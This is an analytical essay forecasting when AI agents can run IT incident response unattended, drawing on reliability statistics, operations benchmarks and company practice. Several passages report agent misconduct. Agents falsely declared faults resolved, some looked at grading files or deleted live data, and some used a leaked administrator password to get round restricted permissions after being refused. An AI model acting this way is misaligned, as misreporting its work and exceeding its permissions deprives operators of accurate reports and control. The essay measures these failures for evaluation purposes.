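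*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises operators to measure reliability per step on their own tasks. It also advises them to plan for a lower success rate than a constant failure rate per step would imply, because the failure rate rises as a task goes on. Its projections of 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100 steps don't fit that warning well, since an agent with a constant failure rate that succeeded 42% of the time over 8 steps would almost never complete 100 steps. The projections presumably average over agents or tasks of very different reliability.

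A forecaster does not need to settle the dispute over hazards to estimate the 99% horizon, because the estimate depends only on the average success rate at each task length. But the dispute does weaken the case for the Weibull curve, which Ord slightly preferred because he found it more plausible in advance. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is at least as plausible. It would also be better for operators, who could handle the kinds of incident that defeat the agent themselves and delegate the rest.

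### How much evidence 99% requires

METR's data cannot show which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly where failures are rare. METR fitted the data in about a dozen ways and compared how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, but the Weibull and most other logistic versions did about as well.

Kwa explains that the 80% horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks had made the whole curve too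 shallow.

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. METR therefore tried a curve on which agents fail even the easiest tasks one time in 200. On that curve, the log-logistic 99% horizon in the table would fall from 8 minutes to less than 4. If agents failed even the shortest tasks one time in 50, they would have no 99% horizon.

Errors in task lengths add to the problem. METR relies on expert estimates for 29% of its tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and calculates that one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. If an agent fails a four-hour task that METR has listed as taking one hour, the failure counts as one on a one-hour task, and the curve underestimates the agent's reliability. Several of the 99% horizons above also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that length is a poor predictor of difficulty.

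Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. METR had 228 tasks for the whole range from seconds to more than 20 hours. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98% and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and time.

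The figure of 300 matches a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If an agent fails with probability *q*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no failures, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing 99% reliability at that confidence level takes 300 successes in a row, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 475.

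The next table applies this to the shop's break-even requirements, assuming that all four of its monthly incidents are of the relevant kind. The rule of three is accurate only when failures are rare, so the first two rows use the exact formula.

| Extra cost of a failed action | Required success rate | Successes in a row needed | Time at four incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17% | 2 | 2 weeks |
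| 120 minutes | 79% | 13 | 3 months |
| 1,000 minutes | 97.5% | 120 | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 minutes | 99.75% | 1,200 | 25 years |

Repeating the same test is a poor substitute for new incidents. According to figures from Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, METR's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. Passing one test 300 times mostly shows that an agent can pass that test. The agent also won't stay the same for 25 years, and each new model makes the old one's record less relevant.

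A vendor can collect evidence much faster by pooling its customers' incidents. With a thousand customers like the shop, it would see 1,200 incidents in nine days. For the pooled evidence to be useful, the incidents would have to be similar enough for one customer's record to apply to another, and someone would have to check whether the agent had been right, which ilert's customers seldom do. This kind of evidence most easily justifies approving an agent to handle common failures with reversible fixes.

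Reliability is hardest to show for destructive actions, because they require the longest record and usually come up least often. If only one incident in ten requires the shop to restore damaged data, building that record would take 250 years instead of 25. The shop would have to rehearse such incidents on a copy of its systems, or make the action reversible so that a lower standard applies.

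## Test scores on single incidents and what they predict

A forecaster who doubts that software skills carry over to operations can test agents on incidents directly. Researchers break a running application on purpose, ask an agent to diagnose and fix it, and record how often it succeeds. The forecaster tracks the best score over time, chooses a passing mark and estimates when agents will reach it. This estimates only when agents will pass the test, so the forecaster still has to add the deployment lag.

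The forecast date depends heavily on which test is used. On one test of diagnosis, the best score rose by nine percentage points in six months. On a test of both diagnosis and mitigation, agents improved from 45% to 100% between July and October 2026.

### How one test item works

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 90 problems and gives the code for one of them. The code starts a small social network on a Kubernetes cluster and simulates people using it. It then sets the wrong network port for the service that handles user accounts, so users' requests begin to fail.

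The agent has much the same evidence as an on-call engineer. It can query metrics, logs and traces, and run commands on the cluster. Agents typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before they changed anything.

The agent then submits a written diagnosis, and a second AI model grades it against the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about whether the agent found the right component, three about whether it identified the fault (here, the wrong port), and three about whether it correctly described the extent of the failure. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass, so an agent that gets one whole group wrong always fails. Clark and colleagues had an expert independently label 100 diagnoses, and the grader agreed with the expert on 95.

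Next the agent tries to fix the system, without being told whether its diagnosis was right. When it signals that it has finished, a program checks whether the fault is gone and users' requests succeed again. SREGym counts a run as an end-to-end success only if the diagnosis is correct and the mitigation succeeds.

Real systems also produce minor disturbances unrelated to the incident. To imitate these, half of the experiments added two short disturbances every five minutes, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. This noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and a few found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

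### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Incidents looked very hard for AI in 2025. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *ITBench* from 102 IT work scenarios, and agents using the best models of the time resolved only 11.4% of those in site reliability engineering. Even that test could be too lenient, because a script that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of its 18 mitigation problems, according to Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ITBench. Restarting clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

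IBM, which developed ITBench, then worked with Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on a version limited to diagnosis. The company's *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes 59 tasks, 19 of which are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. The agent receives a recording of an incident, with no access to a live system, and searches the files to name the components responsible. In one task, users cannot reach an application's front end, and the correct answer is a network policy that blocks all of its ports. When the test came out on 27 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, at 47%. In late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%.

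Success rates varied more on SREGym's 90 live problems. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for operations, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Across all agents and models, with and without noise, success rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for mitigation. The table gives the results without noise. Its last column covers 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier tests didn't include.

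| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Mitigation | End to end | End to end, new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

The best mitigation rate, 78.5%, is just below the 79% the shop would require if a mistake added two hours. But noise lowered that agent's rate to 61.1%.

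The new kinds of failure mostly start below the application or have more than one cause. In one problem, a disk returns occasional read errors, which crash the databases on that machine. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times, but both blamed the application's error handling and never proposed examining the disk.

Another group of problems involves self-sustaining overloads. A brief slowdown makes requests time out, the application retries them up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the slowdown has ended. Agents usually found the bad retry setting but almost never noticed the limit on computing resources that had made the system vulnerable, and no agent worked out how the two interacted. On a related problem, where needless memory clean-up was taking up the program's time, one agent blamed a network delay rule that did not exist.

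An agent's overall score depends on the mix of familiar and new kinds of problems in the test. Claude Code solved about 66% of the 77 more familiar problems and 28% of the 13 new ones, or about 61% overall. At a company where half of all incidents were of the new kinds, it would score about 47%.

The highest scores come from SREGym-Lite, a smaller set. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) announced in *Introducing Devin Oncall* on 15 October that an agent from their company, Cognition, had succeeded end to end on every fault. Their chart of each model's best result shows 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 76.5% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 85.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 100% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition ran the evaluation itself, but the public leaderboard also listed a competing agent, CloudThinker, at 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

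Even the number of faults in SREGym-Lite is unclear. Cognition counts 17, while *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), by members of the team that built SREGym, counts 21.

### From scores to a date

A forecaster cannot simply extend a line through the percentages. The best ITBench-AA score rose from 47% to 56.2% in six months, and a straight line through those points passes 100% in April 2029 and keeps going. The usual remedy is to convert each score *p* to log-odds:

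*L = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Log-odds have no upper limit, so a line can rise forever while the score only approaches 100%. Each equal step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. With a score of *L₁* at time *T₁*, a score of *L₂* at time *T₂*, and a passing mark whose log-odds are *M*, the forecast date is

*T = T₂ + (T₂ − T₁) × (M − L₂) / (L₂ − L₁)*

The two ITBench-AA scores have log-odds of −0.12 and 0.25, a rise of 0.37 in six months. A passing mark of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, which is 2.69 above the latest score. At the same pace, agents would reach the passing mark in another 44 months, in July 2030.

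Two data points are a weak basis for a trend line. The test has 59 tasks, so an error of three percentage points in the latest score is less than two tasks. The table shows how far such an error would move the forecast date.

| Passing mark | ITBench-AA, latest score 56.2% | If it were 59.2% | If it were 53.2% | SREGym-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2028 | 2027 | 2029 | Reached in 2026 |
| 95% | 2030 | 2029 | 2032 | Reached in 2026 |
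| 99% | 2032 | 2031 | 2035 | Reached in 2026 |

The forecaster also has to choose which date to use for the second score. GPT-5.6 Sol was available before GPT-6 Astra, so its record was probably months old by late November. Using the model's release date makes the climb steeper, but it also means that no later model on the leaderboard has improved on the score.

The difference in pace between the two tests is larger than any of these errors. On SREGym-Lite, agents went from 45.1% to 85.3%, a rise of 1.95 in log-odds, and then to 100%, all between July and October. At ITBench-AA's pace, the rise to 85.3% alone would take 32 months.

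METR's trend implies a rate of improvement between those of the two tests. On METR's curve, each doubling of the time horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a fixed set of tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, six months should add about 1.0, which would have taken the best ITBench-AA score from 47% to 71%. The other test's climb from 45.1% to 85.3% should have taken about a year. Agents therefore improved at little more than a third of the implied pace on ITBench-AA and at several times that pace on the other test. The two tests probably don't measure the same underlying skill in handling incidents.

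### Why the scores do not form one series

ITBench's 11.4% from July 2025 is the share of incidents that agents resolved, while ITBench-AA's 47% from May 2026 measures how precisely they named the causes of recorded incidents. A line through both scores is much steeper than the line from ITBench-AA alone and reaches 95% almost three years earlier, in October 2027. Part of the rise between the two scores may come from the change of task.

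On ITBench-AA, a model scores zero for an attempt if it misses any of the true causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that were right. The benchmark score is therefore not a success rate. If every incident had a single cause, a model that always named that cause and one wrong component would score 50%, and so would a model that gave a perfect answer half the time and missed the cause otherwise. An on-call engineer would much prefer the first model, since checking two components takes little time.

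The scoring can even penalise an agent for investigating too far. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives the example of a model that finds the right cause and also names the tool the testers used to create the failure. The tool counts as a wrong answer, even though it did trigger the failure. Some of the gap between 56% and 100% may therefore come from the answer key and the scoring rule, and better diagnosis would not necessarily close it.

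Recordings and live systems also test different abilities. An agent with a recording can only read what someone saved. In a live system it can try a change and see what happens, so it can often recover from a poor diagnosis. In SREGym, agents with a wrong diagnosis still restored the system in 22% to 62% of cases. Some applied a standard remedy for the symptom without knowing the cause, and others formed a new theory when they saw that the failure persisted. Clark and colleagues argue that a recorded snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. However, recordings are the same for every model, which may make scores easier to compare.

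Scores also depend on the tools around the model. ITBench-AA gives every model the same basic tools, while SREGym tests a model and an agent together. Using Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code diagnosed 73% of SREGym problems and Stratus diagnosed 62%. Cognition's chart for SREGym-Lite starts with a model running in Claude Code and ends with models running in Cognition's own agent, Devin Oncall, which has a second agent that reviews its reasoning and challenges weak conclusions. Some of the rise to 100% may therefore be due to better tools around the model.

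GPT-6 Astra's results show how much these differences can matter. It scored 100% on SREGym-Lite in two separate agents but was outside the top three on ITBench-AA, which puts it below 52.5%. It averaged 12.9 turns per task on ITBench-AA, the fewest of any model. It may have stopped too soon, which a reviewing agent would help to correct.

More tests are arriving, each with its own tasks and scoring. *ORCA-Bench*, for example, is another test of diagnosis, created by Gong, Choi and colleagues at the company Traversal with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. Connecting two tests properly would require running the same agents on both and measuring how their scores correspond. SREGym comes closest, because it includes 34 problems adapted from ITBench and another older test, AIOpsLab. The three stronger agents solved 58% to 64% of these problems end to end without noise. That is far above 11.4%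 and suggests real progress since 2025, but the 11.4% score came from a different set of problems.

### What a perfect score shows

Researchers call a test saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between good systems. A saturated test is also not useful for extrapolation. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no line can be fitted through it, and an agent that improves further gets the same score.

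An agent can get a perfect score on a small test and still fail fairly often in production. If it succeeds on all 17 different faults in a test, an operator can be 95% confident only that its success rate on similar faults is above 84%. With 21 faults, that rises to 87%. Repeating the same faults adds little evidence, for the reasons that apply to METR's repeated attempts. The shop could reasonably accept an 84% success rate if a mistake wastes 120 minutes, but it needs 97.5% if a mistake wastes 1,000 minutes.

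The calculation also assumes that the shop's incidents resemble the faults in the test. Rachleff and colleagues conclude that models can find bugs in "contained systems", whereas production involves old, convoluted software and vast amounts of data. They report that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. Clark and colleagues saw agents do the same in SREGym's noisy runs.

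Su and colleagues give another reason for caution about what SREGym-Lite measures. They wrote a program that collects evidence from the cluster and arranges it as a set of options. Jev, a fast and cheap system that can only choose from options it is given, then picks the likely cause. Without a language-model agent, this setup passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%), taking a median of 14.6 seconds. Much of the difficulty in these faults apparently lies in gathering the right evidence, and Su and colleagues knew the test well when they wrote the collector. The result does not cover mitigation, so it cannot be compared directly with the end-to-end scores. A large share of common faults may not need a powerful model, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to automate operations.

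A model that scores 100% on known problems can still fail on most new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to attack software. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Attacking software takes different skills from running it, so scores on incident tests may not drop by the same amount.

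Defenders of the method reply that critics are explaining away the evidence. They argue that when agents reach top scores on a test within months, it is a sign of fast progress, whatever the test's flaws, and that critics tend to call a test too easy only after AI has passed it. They say nobody called incidents easy in 2025, when agents resolved about one in nine. They also argue that peculiarities of SREGym-Lite cannot explain high scores on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. They conclude that the slow climb on ITBench-AA reflects its scoring more than AI's ability, and that a forecast of 2030 is far too late.

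The reply is persuasive for incidents like those in SREGym-Lite. Two separately built agents now handle all of them, so a forecaster should treat the ability to handle well-defined faults in contained systems, at least in tests, as having arrived in 2026. The reply is less persuasive about how quickly AI is improving, because a sudden jump in the score can also reflect how similar the faults are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a modest improvement can let agents handle nearly all of them at once, whereas the same improvement raises the score only a little if their difficulty varies widely.

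The leap is also weak evidence about the failures on which agents did worst. The published results for the 13 SREGym problems with new kinds of failure come from models of early 2026, and today's models would probably do better. SREGym is well suited to measuring how much better, because it can create 3,623 combinations of fault and component, and its 90 problems use only 2.5% of them. A high score on a random sample of the rest would be much stronger evidence of fast progress than a perfect score on 17 faults. It would still cover only one incident at a time, with a check soon after the fix, so newer tests such as Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon examine whether repairs last and whether agents can keep a service running.

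## Tests of lasting repair and continuous operation

A test that checks a service once, soon after the fix, would count the shop's rollback as a success, even though the next deployment would bring the slowdown back. It might also pass an agent that restored service by deleting a queue of customers' orders. An agent left in charge has to make repairs that last and do no other damage, often while new faults appear. Several tests from 2026 measure some of these abilities, and agents do much worse on most of them than on SREGym-Lite.

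### Repairs under continuing traffic

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 tasks on three applications: a chat service modelled on Slack, the business software ERPNext and the online-shop platform Saleor. Simulated users send requests throughout, and the agent has an hour and narrow permissions. After the agent stops, a program grades the repair with two gates, and an attempt must clear both to pass. The outcome gate measures errors, response times and completed requests during three minutes of fresh traffic. The safety gate restarts the affected service, or repeats the fault's trigger, to check that the fix holds. It also fails any agent that damaged protected data or changed a setting outside the task's scope.

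Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 attempts in all. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring about 64% at its second-highest level and averaging 59% across levels. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%, and no other model averaged more than 44%. The top two models had both scored 100% on SREGym-Lite.

Agents seldom failed because they couldn't find the fault. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of episodes they carried out every action in the reference solution. Yet only 59% of those episodes passed, and the other 672 failed.

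About half of these failures (340) happened only because the service had not recovered when the agent declared the job done. Sometimes a backlog was still draining or a restart was unfinished. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that the agent never cleared. In nearly all the other failures (329), the agent failed a safety check. In 145 cases it had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it had set a connection limit correctly and then raised it too far.

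Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. Waiting longer would not be enough to solve this. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Agents that changed nothing further after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Some agents may have spoiled a good repair by continuing to work on it, and others may have kept working because the repair had visibly failed. The figures do not separate these two cases.

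Agents also stopped after fixing part of the problem. In 595 episodes on the twelve tasks with more than one fault, the agent made only some of the necessary repairs. It declared the job complete in 549 of them, and only 15 passed.

In a separate experiment, quick checks misled an agent. An outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved, each time after a test write that succeeded before the fault returned.

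More reasoning helped little. Eight of the models had the same five effort settings, and their combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty range for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so there may be no real gain. These results don't justify assuming that operators can close the gap by running today's models at higher effort settings.

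The test has only 20 tasks, 13 of which use the chat service, and the confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's 59% runs from 43% to 74%. The paper's counts of passing attempts also differ by about 90 between analyses, which is too few to change the main finding. A repair that survives a few minutes and a restart can count as lasting but still fail days later.

GPT-6 Astra's success was uneven across tasks, as GPT-5's was in METR's tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times in a row 41% of the time, but this figure would be about 21% if all the tasks were equally hard. It failed all 15 attempts on each of four tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved one of those four in 13 of 15 attempts. An operator could therefore resolve more incidents with two models than with the better one alone, if it could tell which to trust on a given incident.

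### From a correct diagnosis to a safe repair

An agent can also identify a fault correctly and choose the wrong remedy. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) injected eight kinds of fault into a demonstration shop and recorded 302 incidents. A model received the logs, metrics and system state, named the faulty service and the type of fault, and then chose a recovery operation and its target. The five strongest set-ups named the right service in 91% to nearly 100% of incidents but chose a valid recovery in only 37% to 60%. Even when a model identified both the service and the fault type correctly, its action was invalid 40% to 62% of the time.

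A few kinds of fault account for most of this gap. The models almost always recovered from crashed programs, overloaded processors and slow networks, which are fixed by restarting the service or running more copies of it. No model recovered from any of the 96 faults in DNS, the system that programs use to look up each other's addresses. Restarting the service does not fix these faults, because the agent has to repair the lookup itself. Without those 96 incidents, the best model's rate rises from 60% to 88%.

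The study probably makes agents look worse than they are. Each model chose once and could not see the result and try again, as agents in SREGym often did to recover from a poor diagnosis. Many of the DNS plans failed because they left out a required field naming the dependency to repair. Qi and colleagues also replayed one model's plans on a live system, where all 146 plans that matched the answer key restored service. But they counted only those plans as successes, so the replay cannot show whether any plans outside the answer key would have worked.

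*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems on 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases. On average, the systems diagnosed 32.7% of the faults, achieved the required recovery in 19.6% of cases, and did so without breaking a safety rule in 12.4%. The best system recovered the database safely in 17.9% of cases, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators.

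The human score matters because it shows that an impossibly strict standard is not the reason for low scores. Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon report no human score. The automated results from the test that does report one date from July 2026, when its database agents ran on GPT-5.5, and each system tried each fault only once. The strongest models of December would probably do better, but *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer test with 454 expert-annotated database problems, reports persistent limits in several agents.

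*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents leave undone after they restore service. Its 12 tasks range from restoring power to a physical machine to removing a crashed server from a database cluster. Across 18 combinations of model and coding tool, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed everything in 77.8% of attempts.

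The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it is less alarming than it looks. One task recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry. Strong agents got the data flowing again but left the incident marked as open, and only 1 of 54 attempts closed it. The durability figure is more worrying because a fault that returns after a restart is harder for an operator to tolerate than a stale marker, although the figure is based on only 162 checks.

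Some agents did harm while investigating. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent at least once opened a damaged database before saving its log of recent changes, which can destroy the evidence needed for recovery. An AI reviewer also flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky. Most were attempts to look at the grading files, but a few deleted live data on the system under repair. Under the break-even rule, one such command can outweigh hundreds of good repairs.

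### Sixty faults in an hour

All of these tests give the agent one task at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put an agent in charge of a running application for 90 minutes and injected about 60 faults during the first hour. On average, about six faults were active at once. Some were code changes that passed the service's own tests and then caused trouble in production.

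The agent is not told when a fault begins. Every two minutes it starts up, reads all the alerts so far, and has 110 seconds to investigate and act. It keeps its notes from one turn to the next. Because faults overlap, the agent has to work out which alerts come from the same fault. On one application, 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

The score gives partial credit for each fault:

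*score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3*

For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent linked it to the right alerts, *b* is 1 if it named the responsible service and the faulty component or setting, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault while the fault was still active; otherwise, each is 0. Because the formula multiplies these values, a repair earns nothing unless the agent completed the two earlier steps. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, *d* is 1 and the whole score is halved. An agent that fully handles one fault out of four, links a second to its alerts and misses the other two scores 33.3.

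The agent with the best overall score, 41.3, repaired only 1.7% of the faults. Such a gap is possible because an agent could score 66.7 without repairing anything. The highest repair rate, 2.4%, came from a script with no AI model, which restarts services, rolls them back or adds capacity according to a fixed table. The script also had the second-best overall score, 33.5. Some agents made matters worse. With one of them in charge, users suffered about one and a half times as much disruption as with no agent.

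These figures understate what current agents can do, partly because Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept each run under $8. Kimi K2.5 had done much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SREGym. The turns are also shorter than the median of 3.3 minutes that much stronger agents in Incident-Arena needed to take their first correct action.

Most people would miss the deadline too. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it is made before then. An on-call engineer who took the usual five minutes to start work would repair almost nothing in time.

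The faults also come far more often than in normal production. At four incidents a month, the shop would take 15 months to accumulate about 60. Tian and colleagues chose this density to stress the agents and ran lighter versions for comparison. One agent using Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% when there were about 60. Its success at linking faults to alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%. The lighter runs also left every fault active until the end, so the extra time to repair them explains some of the difference.

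A strong model with a normal workload would probably repair far more than 2.4% of the faults, so the test is more useful for showing where agents fail under pressure than for estimating how many faults they can repair. In the full runs, 44 of the same agent's 46 actions targeted a service with a real fault, but the agent never repaired it. As in Qi and colleagues' study, the agent found the right place but applied the wrong remedy.

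### The slowest stage sets the date

A forecaster can split incident response into diagnosis, action and verification. Verification here means confirming that service has recovered, that the fix will last and that nothing else has broken. An agent can work unattended only when it is good enough at all of them, so the date is roughly

*T = the latest of T(diagnosis), T(action) and T(verification)*

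Each date comes from a separate trend line, fitted in log-odds as for the single-incident tests. The passing mark for each stage has to be higher than the mark for the whole job, because failing any stage fails the whole job. To succeed 95% of the time overall, an agent needs a success rate of about 98.3% at each of three equally reliable stages.

An example with invented starting scores shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent gets 90% of diagnoses right, chooses the right action for 70% of those, and properly completes and verifies 60% of those repairs. Suppose also that diagnosis and choice of action improve by about 2.0 in log-odds a year, the pace METR's trend implies, while completion and verification improve by about 0.74 a year, the pace on ITBench-AA.

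| December | Diagnosis | Action | Verification | Whole incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 38% |
| 2027 | 99% | 95% | 76% | 71% |
| 2028 | Over 99% | 99% | 87% | 86% |
| 2029 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 2030 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97% | 97% |

The agent reaches 95% reliability in spring 2030. A forecaster who tracked only diagnosis would expect this in April 2027, and one who tracked the whole incident and drew a line through the first two years would expect it in mid-2029. Even the second forecast is too early, because the early gains come from the stages that improve faster and stop once those stages are nearly perfect.

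Nobody has published scores for all three stages on the same tasks at two dates far enough apart to fit such lines. Comparing successive models on Incident-Arena is a partial substitute. Claude Opus 5 carried out the full fix in 48% of episodes and passed 36%, while Opus 5.5 carried out the full fix in 74% and passed 54%. The ratio of passes to full fixes stayed at about three in four, so nearly all the improvement came from better action. The ratio fell from 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is the exception, with a ratio of 84%. These ratios are rough, since a few episodes pass without the full fix, but they give some reason to expect verification to lag behind action.

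For databases, the human administrators' score of 93.4% is a natural passing mark. To reach it from 17.9%, agents would have to gain about 4.2 in log-odds. Starting from July 2026, they would match the administrators in about August 2028 at the pace METR's trend implies, or in early 2032 at ITBench-AA's pace. The 2028 date would be too late if GPT-6 Astra has already jumped ahead on these faults, as it did on SREGym-Lite.

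One objection to multiplying the three rates is that the result is too pessimistic. An agent that notices its fix has failed can form a new diagnosis, so better verification also raises the success rate of the earlier stages. Verification is therefore even more important to track, since progress there would bring the forecast date forward.

### Better models or better tools

Better models should remove the failures that come from poor reasoning, such as restarting a service to fix a DNS fault or declaring success after fixing one of two faults. In one SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules blocked. It reached the correct remedy, a rollback, two minutes before the fault ended, too late for it to take effect. A model with better judgement would have started with the rollback. The jump from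 48% to 74% between two versions of Claude Opus suggests that such failures are already becoming less common.

Other failures need only a better tool. The shop could use a program that keeps each incident open until checkout has stayed fast for ten minutes and survived a restart. Such a program would have caught the 756 failed episodes in Incident-Arena in which agents declared success while the service was still outside its healthy range. The agent would still have to finish the repair, but the program would show that the repair was incomplete. A cap built into the tool that changes connection limits would have stopped agents from raising them too far, and a form that rejects a DNS repair with no target would have caught the missing field. A closing checklist might be enough to ensure that agents clear the incident marker.

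Operators can add checks like these in months, without waiting for a new model, so agents could become usable earlier than the trend in test scores implies. But the checks take work to set up. Fu and colleagues had to measure how each application ran normally before they could define recovery, and a company would have to do the same for every service it hands over to an agent.

Tighter permissions only partly protect data from an agent's mistakes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models database tasks with hidden hazards, such as a vague request to clean up test data. They compared the usual starting account, often an administrator's, with a restricted one that could not delete whole tables on most systems. The restricted account ended the loss of original data on two of the database systems but barely reduced it on four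 others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, where agents could still delete individual rows. Operators cannot easily withdraw that permission, because an agent needs it to clear duplicated records after an incident.

Restrictions can also prompt agents to look for a way around them. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a table, and agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused one of their commands.

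Backups were more effective. When a script made the mistakes, each vendor's minimum recommended backup recovered every protected row on all four relational databases tested. A working backup therefore also reduces how reliable the agent needs to be. The models in the study were far weaker than today's best models, whose error rates may differ, but the backup results do not depend on the model.

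## What companies let agents do in production, and where they stop

Companies that use AI agents on live systems usually let them read nearly everything but change very little. The agent investigates an alert alone, and a person approves the next step. A few companies, including Google and customers of Cognition, which makes Devin Oncall, let agents do more on some incidents.

### Agents that investigate

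The Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, uses an agent to triage production incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes the system. In one incident, at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm reported that an AI model's responses were stalling halfway. By 2:46 the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket, with its evidence, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it and replied with a one-sentence instruction.

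The agent can read logs, tickets and the state of the team's cloud accounts. When unsupervised, it has read-only credentials, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. It may draft a fix, but an engineer must review it, and only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, but that percentage is a poor guide to risk because one harmful change can matter more than thousands of reads.

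In a typical month the agent completes about 250 investigations unattended, in a median of 13.6 minutes. Birol Yildiz estimated that a diagnosis by hand takes 10 to 45 minutes, so the agent saves time by starting at once rather than by working much faster. It also runs searches that few people would attempt at night. In one case it matched every error to a routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated sections. That led to the discovery of a hidden bug in software the service depends on. Somarouthu does not say what share of the diagnoses were right.

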